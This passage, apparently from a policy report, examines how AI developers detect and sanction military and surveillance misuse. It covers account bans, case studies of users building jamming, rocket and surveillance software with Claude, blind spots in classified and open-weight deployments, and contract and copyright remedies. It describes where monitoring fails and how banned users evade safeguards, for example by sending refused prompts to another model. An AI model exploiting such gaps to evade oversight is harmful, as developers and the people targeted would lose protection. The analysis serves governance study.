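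Users banned by Anthropic or OpenAI can appeal, first to the company that banned them. Anthropic's users log in to the closed account and fill in a form, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service. It says that it "may" notify users of its reasons, but does not promise to. It says it may act against people who submit clearly unfounded complaints. EU law also provides for out-of-court settlement of some disputes, which OpenAI covers in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

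Banned users can come back. Anthropic shut down the platform behind the chikungunya application in May 2026, and its operator returned within days. The platform had also been sending prompts to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Users can evade each of the other safeguards too, so a developer that relies on enforcement has to keep finding the same people.

### Four cases from 2026

The clearest military link in Anthropic's September report concerns a user in China who built software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The software had about 16 modules. It estimated what an opponent's radars could detect, ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming aircraft to them over multi-day campaigns. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and Patriot missile batteries.

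Anthropic used technical data about the account and content that its safeguards had flagged to tie the user to Chinese research institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. It banned the linked accounts and used the findings to improve its safeguards. The software's explicit purpose is strong evidence of forbidden work, but who did it is harder to assess because Anthropic has not published the account data. The ban came only after the suite had gone through 12 versions and the user had connected it to another model on an internal network, beyond Anthropic's reach.

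A group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres and a family of other missiles. It used several copies of Claude, one to write guidance software, one to do research and one to check the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed.

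That question is unusually good evidence because it connects the conversation to a real launch. Anthropic found no sign that the group had fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts and passed information to public and private partners. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude, so the ban ended Claude's engineering help but the group kept what it had already made. Anthropic does not name an organisation behind the group or explain how it established the location.

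In Mali, a single subscriber used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the subscriber's request, the part that writes a dossier on any phone number stopped requiring a warrant. Anthropic judged the subscriber to be a consultant in Bamako, the capital, and closed the account, but Lakana 360 kept running because it uses other models on local machines. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The Malian case supports his point about cost, since a national interception system would once have needed a team of engineers.

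OpenAI caught a similar project at a much earlier stage. Accounts that probably originated in China asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them and send out risk alerts. The users wrote in simplified Chinese and repeatedly used Chinese police terms, asking for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai. OpenAI inferred that they were probably supporting the aims of the Chinese Communist Party, but could not identify their institution. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI banned the accounts.

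Claude did substantial work for users in the Chinese jamming project, the Yemeni group and the Malian platform before Anthropic stopped them. Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel, so the published cases don't measure how often the safeguards work. They do show that investigators can identify weapons and surveillance work once enough of it has accumulated in an account. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), published shortly after the report, drew attention to the fact that a late ban does nothing for people whom users have already selected with Claude. Chinese officials had used it to choose people for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring.

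### What the enforcement figures count

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The earliest totals in the table come from *Platform Security* (2025), and the rest come from later editions of the same disclosures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
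| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the company gives no reason with the figures. Bulk registration of fake accounts probably explains part of the rise, since the September report describes networks of thousands of accounts that Chinese AI companies used to copy Claude's abilities. Reversals grew even faster than bans. A larger share of the bans may have been mistaken, or Anthropic may have become more willing to admit mistakes, and the totals fit either explanation.

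The share of appeals that succeed does not show how often bans are mistaken, because users appealed only about 3.5% of the account bans from early 2026. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban, and an innocent user may switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page covers government requests for data and reports of child abuse material, but gives no total for banned accounts. The closest public figure is the more than 40 malicious networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. One network can contain many accounts, so this figure can't be compared with Anthropic's millions of banned accounts. OpenAI also publishes moderation data by type of violation, but they cover only EU users and count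 warnings as suspensions.

OpenAI has also had at least one large failure. A reply in a thread on its user forum, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, mentions a mass suspension of accounts on July 5, 2026. The company's status updates later listed the incident as resolved. The thread does not show how many people lost access.

None of these totals separates out weapons or military use. Anthropic has published a study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, though it included only cases with enough detail to analyse. For weapons, there are six case studies but no count. Both companies can produce exact numbers when they have to. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material and Anthropic sent 15,079. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it,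 but no comparable duty covers a user who designs a missile.

Even a count of bans by reason would be hard to interpret. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers under its regional rules and the anti-torpedo designer under both its regional and weapons rules, so a count of weapons bans would leave out some of the people who worry it most. European regulators may eventually learn more. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the stricter tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* explains that this gave the Commission powers to investigate the service and gave OpenAI four months to start meeting extra duties, which include assessing risks to public security.

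## What developers can see on classified networks, through contractors and in downloaded models

Anthropic caught the Yemeni rocket group and the Malian surveillance project because it could examine what they had typed. It can't do that for much government work, because the model may run on a classified network or inside another company's product. An open-weight model may run on a machine its developer doesn't know about.

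### Claude on classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic makes for national security customers. In its order of August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

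Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitoring safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores either. The safeguard can't block an answer or change the model's behaviour, so the scores are useful only if somebody in the government looks at them.

Anthropic supplies the model to the department or one of its main contractors and has no further role in the deployment. The deployed copy does not change with use, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The company cannot patch the model as it could ordinary software, so it has to train a new one to change how Claude Gov behaves. Cloud providers and the department then test the new model on prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic does not supervise the tests, and the department decides when to put the new model into service.

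Both sides of the dispute can cite these facts. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, warned in a March memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The court found no evidence that it could. But if Anthropic can't interfere with an operation, it also can't stop one that its usage policy forbids. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic could not have detected it from its own systems.

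Training is the one technical control that stays with the model after delivery. If Claude Gov has been trained to refuse a request, it can do so on a network that Anthropic can't reach. The department's remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly train its own "moral and policy judgments" into a future model. That fear has some basis, because nobody can read a model's parameters and list what it will refuse, and testers find only the behaviours they think to look for. However, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

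There is also an argument for not letting the developer see how its model is used. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that a state should own the logs, the rules on refusals and the choice of model version, and should be able to switch suppliers. The state is legally accountable for what its forces do, so a supplier that controls these things gains influence over military decisions without sharing that accountability. The paper is purely conceptual, but the Claude Gov arrangement already resembles what it recommends. Inspectors or legislators can still use state-owned logs for oversight, but the developer must rely on the customer's honesty to enforce its usage policy.

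### OpenAI's cloud-only design

OpenAI presented its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon as stronger than those of other labs, which it said had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Under the agreement, the models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates the safety stack, including the classifiers. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

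If the system works as described, OpenAI has far more control than Anthropic had, because its classifiers can stop a request, while Anthropic could not read a risk score. But verifying that nobody violates the limits is harder than catching some violations, and much of the necessary evidence never appears in a prompt.

Suppose an analyst gives a model drone images of 40 vehicles and asks which are most likely to be missile launchers. In one headquarters, an officer checks the list, rejects half of it and sends the rest to a commander. In another, software passes the top ten straight to armed drones. The prompts and answers could be identical, so a classifier could not distinguish the two uses. Surveillance is hard to classify for a different reason. A list of phone numbers doesn't show which ones belong to Americans, or whether an agency collected them deliberately or while watching someone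 else.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a February 27 memo to staff that The Information later published. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he also called much of OpenAI's and the department's messaging "just straight up lies". Amodei was not a neutral judge, because he wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The vehicle example supports part of his criticism, since a classifier alone can't verify compliance with the limit on weapons. But calling the safety layer "theater" overstates the problem, because a classifier can still stop a user who openly asks for something forbidden.

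OpenAI responds that it doesn't rely on any one safeguard. An engineer at the headquarters could see what happens to the list of vehicles, and the contract and the law apply even where the classifiers fail. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines and that the signed agreement includes those restrictions.

### What the released contracts add

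Some evidence about the engineers emerged that month in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. An amendment dated February 27 confirms an important part of OpenAI's account. It provides for the company's engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world.

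The engineers' stated job, however, is to help government staff install and use the system, which makes it awkward for them to inspect how a command uses it. An engineer who saw a breach could not freely describe classified work to colleagues without clearance, and those colleagues may include the people who would decide whether to end the contract.

The amendment also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted completely. The section might give OpenAI the inspection rights it needs, or it might leave oversight to the department. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents, but it was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the comparison proves little so far.

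Another document shows that the department wanted fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on an updated contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The records request covered only signed documents, and a government lawyer confirmed that this one was signed, then retracted that within hours. A separate document, signed on February 6, shows that OpenAI accepted some version of the update, but not which one. OpenAI itself says the department proposed the clause, so it was seeking to weaken one of the safeguards that OpenAI relies on.

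The exclusion of intelligence agencies such as the NSA is the limit OpenAI could check most easily, because it depends on who has access rather than on what they ask. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) in March that he did not believe this provision was in the contract. He inferred this rather than quoting the contract, reasoning that the provision would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

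OpenAI can probably detect some breaches, but the public evidence doesn't show that it can independently verify compliance with its limits, as it claims it can. Its staff need government clearances and work at sites the government controls. If the approval rule in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 covers classifiers, OpenAI also needs the government's permission to tighten the classifiers that monitor the government's use.

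### Whether an autonomous weapon needs the model on board

OpenAI also argues that its cloud-only rule keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on an "edge device", a computer at the point of use, such as one inside a drone. This is a strong practical point, since an enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and a weapon that depends on a distant data centre is of little use once the link fails. The most capable models also need far more computing power than a small drone can carry.

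But the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the computing happens. A model in a data centre could search satellite images for missile launchers, choose which to attack and send the coordinates to a battery that fires automatically. The missiles would need only ordinary guidance. The model could also assign targets to a group of drones before take-off and leave simpler software on board to steer them.

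The cloud-only rule therefore keeps OpenAI's hosted models out of weapons that must choose targets while cut off from their base, but not out of systems that choose targets remotely. For those systems, OpenAI relies on its classifiers, its staff and a contract that prohibits such use only where the law or department policy requires human control.

The rule also doesn't cover the two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, that OpenAI released in 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The smaller one can run on a good laptop, and a drone maker could build it into a weapon without signing anything with OpenAI. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has done this. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2026 that the department was not publicly known to use any frontier model within an autonomous weapon.

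### The Maduro operation

The Pentagon used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, so contractors stood between Anthropic and the people using its model. One of those companies was Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces and police. In *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, Albergotti (2026) traced the dispute between Anthropic and the government to changes in how the Pentagon's software fits together.

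In early January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel died in the raid. On February 13, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude both to prepare for the raid and during it. Axios could not establish what Claude had done or whether its use was connected to Palantir.

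Anthropic had no logs of its own to check. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official said the question implied that Anthropic might disapprove because "people were shot". Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reported that the Palantir executive was alarmed and told the Pentagon.

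Anthropic denied that it had expressed concern. Its spokesperson said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The exact words are not public, but the accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since Palantir could have taken a question that Anthropic thought technical as a complaint.

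Michael told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that an Anthropic executive had questioned an operation in a conversation with a software vendor, apparently the same exchange. The court found that the record did not show whether the concern was about Claude's ability to do the task, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use of Claude. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

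The department relied heavily on Claude, then the only frontier model on its classified networks, which helps explain its alarm. Michael said on a podcast that this dependence had come as a shock, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir took the question as a potential threat to their access. A commander planning another raid would want to know that the supplier won't object during the operation.

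Anthropic also had good reason to ask. A developer that can't see prompts has few other ways to learn whether soldiers are using its model for tasks the model does badly, and asking after a raid can't disrupt it. But the government later cited the exchange as grounds for excluding Anthropic, and other developers may now hesitate to ask similar questions.

It isn't publicly known whether Palantir answered. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. The military may well have complied during the raid, because analysing images for human commanders would have broken neither of Anthropic's two main limits. But Anthropic's confidence must have rested on what others told it.

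### Claude in the Maven targeting system

The same lack of information mattered more in the war with Iran. Palantir's Maven Smart System uses Claude and other AI tools to propose and rank targets and help match weapons to them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which relies on the system, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

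On the first day of the campaign, February 28, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 120 children, according to Amnesty International. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. The Pentagon was still investigating in June and had not publicly accepted responsibility. There is no public evidence that Claude helped select the school.

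Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models, because "we don't have access". But he thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objects that he can't know that without knowing how the model was used. The objection is sound about this strike, because even if Amodei might know that Maven's procedures require human approval, he wouldn't know how carefully anyone gave it.

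A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people can work at once, and staff may have prepared targets long in advance, so that average doesn't prove that officers were careless. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that faster targeting could reduce human decisions to a "rubber stamp". To rule that out, Anthropic would need to know who reviewed each target, for how long and with what evidence.

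Anthropic could not have withdrawn the model quickly either. It could have invoked its agreement with the contractor or refused to supply the next version, but the installed copy would have kept running. Wei and Shu point out that once an institution has built its work around one model, the possibility of withdrawal gives the supplier bargaining power. When the model is a static copy on a government network, that power takes effect slowly, as the copy falls behind competing models.

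### Military use of downloaded models

When a model is downloaded, the developer has no contractor to ask about its use. The best-known case involves Meta's Llama, whose licence bans military use. In a June 2024 paper, researchers from three Chinese institutions described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers built ChatBIT by further training a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

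Reuters reported on the paper that November. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but Meta had no way to recall the files or disable the copy. The case is good evidence of a breach but weak evidence that Llama gave China a military advantage, because the researchers had not said whether the army was using ChatBIT.

Later cases have involved Chinese models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, had unveiled a self-driving military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology. DeepSeek's original V3 licence banned military use but R1's did not, so whether this broke a licence depends on the version used. An army that can choose a capable model under a permissive licence doesn't need to use Meta's models in breach of their terms.

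Downloaded models also weaken bans on hosted services, because a banned user can switch to a local model, as the builder of the Malian surveillance platform had already arranged to do.

Developers can't monitor whether users of a downloaded model comply with its licence, because running the model involves no contact with the developer. A download site may record an internet address, but the person who downloads the files can pass them on, and the model runs without an internet connection. Users can also retrain the model and rename it. An outsider who could query the retrained model might recognise its origin, but nobody outside an army can query a model on the army's closed network. Chae and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor, detect or remedy misuse. Meta's case came to light because the researchers published their work, which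 people on a secret project would not do.

### Removing abilities before release

Training a downloadable model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, often at modest cost. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning a dangerous ability. That safeguard applies to every copy and requires no monitoring.

A developer may only be able to remove a capability partially, however. If taking material on cyberattacks out of the training data lowered a model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, the model would still be useful to an attacker. Lowering the score much further would be difficult, because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which the developer has good reason to keep.

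This method suits knowledge that is both dangerous and specialised, such as how to make a particular pathogen more transmissible. It works poorly for most military tasks, because a developer can't remove a model's ability to plan a supply convoy and keep its ability to plan grocery deliveries. Users can also put missing knowledge back, as the ChatBIT researchers did by supplying their own military dialogue. Expert knowledge of weapons would be harder to restore, because the user would need to find the right material and know enough to judge the results.

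The table compares these settings with the developer's own service. The OpenAI row follows the company's description of its design.

| Setting | What the developer can observe | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Prompts, answers and account data, except where it has agreed to keep no records | The model, the classifiers and the published policy | Individual answers and whole accounts |
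| Claude Gov on classified networks | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Only the next model, which the department must accept | Future supply, but not the installed copy |
| OpenAI's cloud service on classified networks | What its classifiers and cleared staff detect; the oversight terms are secret | Its safety stack, possibly only with government approval | Requests that its classifiers catch; it can also end the contract after a breach |
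| Claude inside Palantir's software for the military | What Palantir or the department chooses to disclose | Its terms with Palantir, and the next model | Future supply, but not the installed copy |
| Open-weight models | What users publish or journalists uncover | Only later releases | Nothing after download; it can leave some abilities out beforehand |

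## What the law lets a developer do about a breach

A developer that can't block a forbidden use by technical means still has legal remedies. The most useful one against an ordinary customer is the right to close the account without going to court. Remedies that require a court are weaker than most usage policies suggest, and weakest when the customer is the US government.

### Closing the account

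A developer can suspend or close an account under its own terms without having to prove anything first. A customer who objects has to sue and show that the terms didn't allow it. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that developers could enforce many of their terms in court, but they accept that a company can generally refuse access to anyone it chooses.

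Large business customers are better protected, since a negotiated contract may require notice and a chance to fix the breach. Termination stops only future use, so the developer can't take back the simulation toolkit that the rocket group in Yemen built with Claude's help.

### Damages and injunctions

To win damages, a developer must prove that a contract existed, that the customer broke it and that the breach caused a loss.

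A developer can easily prove that it has a contract with a customer who ticked a box to accept its terms. US courts generally enforce these "clickwrap" terms, which users must accept before they continue. Courts are much less willing to enforce "browsewrap" terms, which are only available through a link on the site. Sign-in pages that state that terms apply, without requiring a separate tick, are more enforceable than browsewrap but less so than clickwrap. The developer may be able to use its own logs to prove that the customer breached the terms.

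A developer that sues for damages would have difficulty proving its loss. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses a model to design a bomb for a drone. The developer has received its fee, and the people the bomb injures are not parties to the contract. The developer could claim the cost of its investigation, but damage to its reputation is difficult to price, and American courts generally don't award damages to punish a breach of contract.

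A developer can seek an injunction, a court order to stop the breach, without putting a dollar figure on the harm. It has to show that money would not be an adequate remedy and that the order would be fair and in the public interest. A weapons case could well meet that test, but the court must also be able to identify the defendant and enforce the order. Most of Anthropic's published weapons cases involved people in China or Russia, where an American injunction would have little effect.

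### Copyright in weights and outputs

Copyright would give a developer stronger rights, because it binds everyone, including people who never accepted any terms. But the developer would have to prove that it owned a copyright and that the defendant infringed it. Henderson and Lemley think most developers would be unable to prove ownership.

Copyright may not protect a model's weights, because it covers only the work of human authors. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The weights are also functional, closer to a procedure than to a piece of writing, and copyright doesn't cover procedures. Courts do protect compiled software, which is also a string of numbers, but Henderson and Lemley argue that a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Outputs may also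 lack a human author, and several developers disclaim ownership of them anyway. The short program that runs a model is probably protected, but users can easily replace it.

Whether copyright covers model weights matters most for open-weight models. An open-source licence gives people permission to copy a work, which they lose if they break its conditions. If the weights aren't protected by copyright, people don't need that permission. Someone who clicked through Meta's licence to download Llama has still made a contract that includes the military ban. But people often re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to any terms.

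### When copyright law overrides a contract

A developer without a copyright can still sue for breach of contract under state law. But Henderson and Lemley argue that the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that amount to copyright claims, even for material that copyright doesn't protect. Otherwise a company could use its terms to control material that Congress left free for everyone.

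Henderson and Lemley rely on two recent decisions. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a contract claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. In 2024 Judge William Alsup, in California, rejected a claim by the social network X against a company that had scraped its public posts. Alsup thought X was using its terms to build a "private copyright system". A ban on training a rival model on a chatbot's answers closely resembles the restrictions in both cases, so Henderson and Lemley expect many courts to refuse to enforce it.

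The strongest reply relies on *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 appeals court decision that many other courts follow. It held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and under that approach preemption almost never defeats a contract claim. A weapons clause has a further defence, which might work even in stricter courts, because it restricts what customers do with a model rather than who may copy text. Henderson and Lemley largely accept this. They think "responsible use" terms have a better chance than bans on competition, and that courts should uphold them unless they disguise a commercial restriction. Alsup said he was not dealing with contracts negotiated between sophisticated parties, which would help a developer in a dispute with a defence contractor.

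The argument is therefore strong against bans on imitating a model, but weak as a defence for a missile designer with a paid account. A contract also binds only the people who made it, which limits the developer more seriously. If a customer has a model draft a list of targets and passes the list to a militia, the developer cannot sue the militia for breach, because they have no contract.

Developers also have a reason to avoid a test case. They trained their models on text scraped from the web, sometimes against the websites' terms, so a ruling that such terms are strictly enforceable could be used against them. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to ban than have companies do it through their terms.

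### The lawsuits so far

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no developer had gone to court for money or an injunction to enforce its terms of use. The nearest case, which did not involve weapons, came from Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a suit the company filed in Virginia in December 2024 against a network it calls Storm-2139. Its members resold access to the service with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

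Microsoft said the conduct broke its terms of use, but its *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies heavily on other laws, chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, says the defendants allegedly got in with stolen API keys, the credentials that identify a paying customer's software.

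Microsoft's case is a poor model for enforcing a usage policy because it involved theft. Website owners used to bring hacking claims against people who had only broken their terms, but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that people with valid access to information don't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. The subscriber who built Mali's surveillance platform seems to have had an ordinary account, and so valid access. Microsoft also sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office has taken the view that getting round a model's safety guardrails does not count as breaking such a lock.

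Developers have taken other complaints to the public and to politicians. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaching its terms by using Claude's answers to train their own models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Anthropic called for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry and policymakers, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI sent a memo about similar conduct to a committee of the House of Representatives. A developer is unlikely to find much better defendants to sue, since these were named companies with money and the alleged breaches were on a huge scale.

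No developer is publicly known to have sued anyone for breaking a weapons, military or surveillance clause. Anthropic's litigation with the US government is about the government's measures against the company.

### When the government breaks the terms

Federal purchasing rules generally let agencies buy commercial software under the licence the supplier offers other customers, as long as the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. This can make a usage policy part of a government contract. Some terms don't apply, such as an open-ended promise to cover the supplier's losses, because officials can't commit money that Congress hasn't provided. GSA's standard terms for commercial licences have also barred suppliers from cutting off an agency they believe is in breach. Since GSA's new AI clause overrides conflicting company policies, a developer that cares about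 a restriction should get it written into the contract itself.

A developer that thinks an agency has broken the contract first takes its claim to the agency's own contracting officer. The officer's decision is final unless the developer appeals in time to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Either body can award money, but generally can't order the agency to stop the breach, which is what the developer would want.

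A developer with a federal contract may have to keep working while a dispute with the agency is unresolved. A federal statute allows agencies to require this, and the standard disputes clause requires contractors to "proceed diligently" until the dispute is resolved. This rule may also have applied to Google's work on Project Maven. Trope notes that commercial contracts seldom contain such a term, and that a contractor who stops work would probably be in serious breach itself.

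The standard clause may not always require a developer to keep working, because it covers only claims "arising under" the contract. Procurement lawyers distinguish these from claims that only "relate to" the contract, which can include a claim that the government broke it in a way no clause provides for. A developer could argue that forbidden surveillance is such a breach and entitles the developer to stop work at once. But agencies can use another version of the clause that covers both kinds of claim, and the Pentagon can choose it where continued work is vital to national security.

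OpenAI has said that it could terminate its Pentagon deal if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". A company can do that under most commercial contracts, but whether OpenAI can do it under this one depends on the disputes and termination clauses, which it hasn't published.

Developers that sell to the government through another company have less recourse. A subcontractor normally can't bring a claim against the agency itself and has to persuade the main contractor to do so. When the military used Claude through Palantir's software, Palantir would have had to bring any claim under its contract, and it had a large business with the Pentagon to protect.

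### Prototype agreements

The Pentagon can also buy technology through "other transaction" agreements, which it uses mainly for research and prototypes. Most ordinary procurement rules, including the statutory disputes process, don't apply to them, so the two sides negotiate their own terms. OpenAI's $200 million award in June 2025 was one of these agreements.

For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), Bowne surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI companies about the two systems. The companies found the Pentagon an attractive customer but disliked fixed requirements and regulations they never faced in the commercial market. Bowne recommends that the Pentagon use other transactions more because they are quicker and more flexible.

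A prototype agreement gives a developer that wants to protect its usage limits the best chance to ask for inspection rights or a right to suspend service. The Pentagon does not have to agree, and it can use the same negotiating freedom to insist on an "any lawful use" term or a duty for the developer to keep performing.

### What the Defense Production Act might compel

The government may also be able to obtain a model from a developer that refuses its terms. On February 24, 2026, US officials told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

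The Defense Production Act's least controversial power lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' when it buys something a company already sells. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. Anthropic's objection wasn't about priority, so two broader powers were more relevant. The president can require a company to accept and perform a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. Courts have rarely had to interpret these powers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two demands the government might have made under them.

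The milder demand was for Claude without the contractual limits. Lawyers disagree about whether that is the same product Anthropic already sells. The government could say that the weights and abilities are identical, that only the terms of sale change, and that the Act lets it set those terms. Anthropic could say that its limits are part of the service, that it sells unrestricted Claude to nobody, and that the Act doesn't clearly let the government order a product that a company doesn't make. The regulations help Anthropic a little, because they let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override both grounds. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act, thought neither side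 had "a slam dunk".

The harsher demand would have been to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, although the government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Courts have also been sceptical when officials find vast powers in vague laws. A magistrate judge rejected one of the FBI's attempts to make Apple unlock iPhones because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority, though the FBI was relying on a weaker statute than the Act. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if choices about training count as expression. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, called the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, a description that fits a retraining order far better than a change in contract terms.

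Refusing a valid order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. But Lawfare reported that by the Friday deadline the administration had apparently dropped the idea of an order and turned to a supply chain risk designation instead. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since an order implies that Claude is essential to national defence, while the designation implies that it is a danger.

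Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they were due to lapse on September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for a stopgap funding law, moved the date to December 11. The stopgap became law on September 2 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*), and the administration was still using the Act in October. A separate bill would extend the Act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

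### A suspected breach on a classified network

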